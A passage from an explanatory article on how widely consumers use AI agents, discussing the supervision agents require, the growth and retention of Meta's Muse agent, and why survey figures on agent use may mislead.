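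Agents require more from users than chatbots do. Forward Future notes that users have to connect their accounts, grant permissions and supervise the results. The Axios reporter, who has covered cybersecurity for years, was at first wary of giving agents access to files and apps, but later used them for a lot of work and household administration. People who can already order a taxi in two taps have little to gain from this setup and supervision.

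Muse, Meta's agent for consumers, is the best sign of wider interest. Olson reports that it reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada about six weeks after its launch. That is around 3% of the two countries' adults, not far below the share of US adults who had used any agent by March. More than a quarter of its users used it daily, often to look for deals online. Unlike Codex, it has attracted millions of people for reasons unrelated to programming. Some of them had to check that Muse had read a bill correctly or put the right things in a shopping cart, so its autonomy is debatable.

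The March figure of about 4% is therefore almost certainly out of date, but repeating the question would not show how many people now use agents regularly. According to the market research firm Sensor Tower, Muse keeps 30% of its users after one week, a higher share than ChatGPT keeps. The other 70% could still truthfully tell Ipsos that they had "ever" used an agent, even if they had opened Muse only once.
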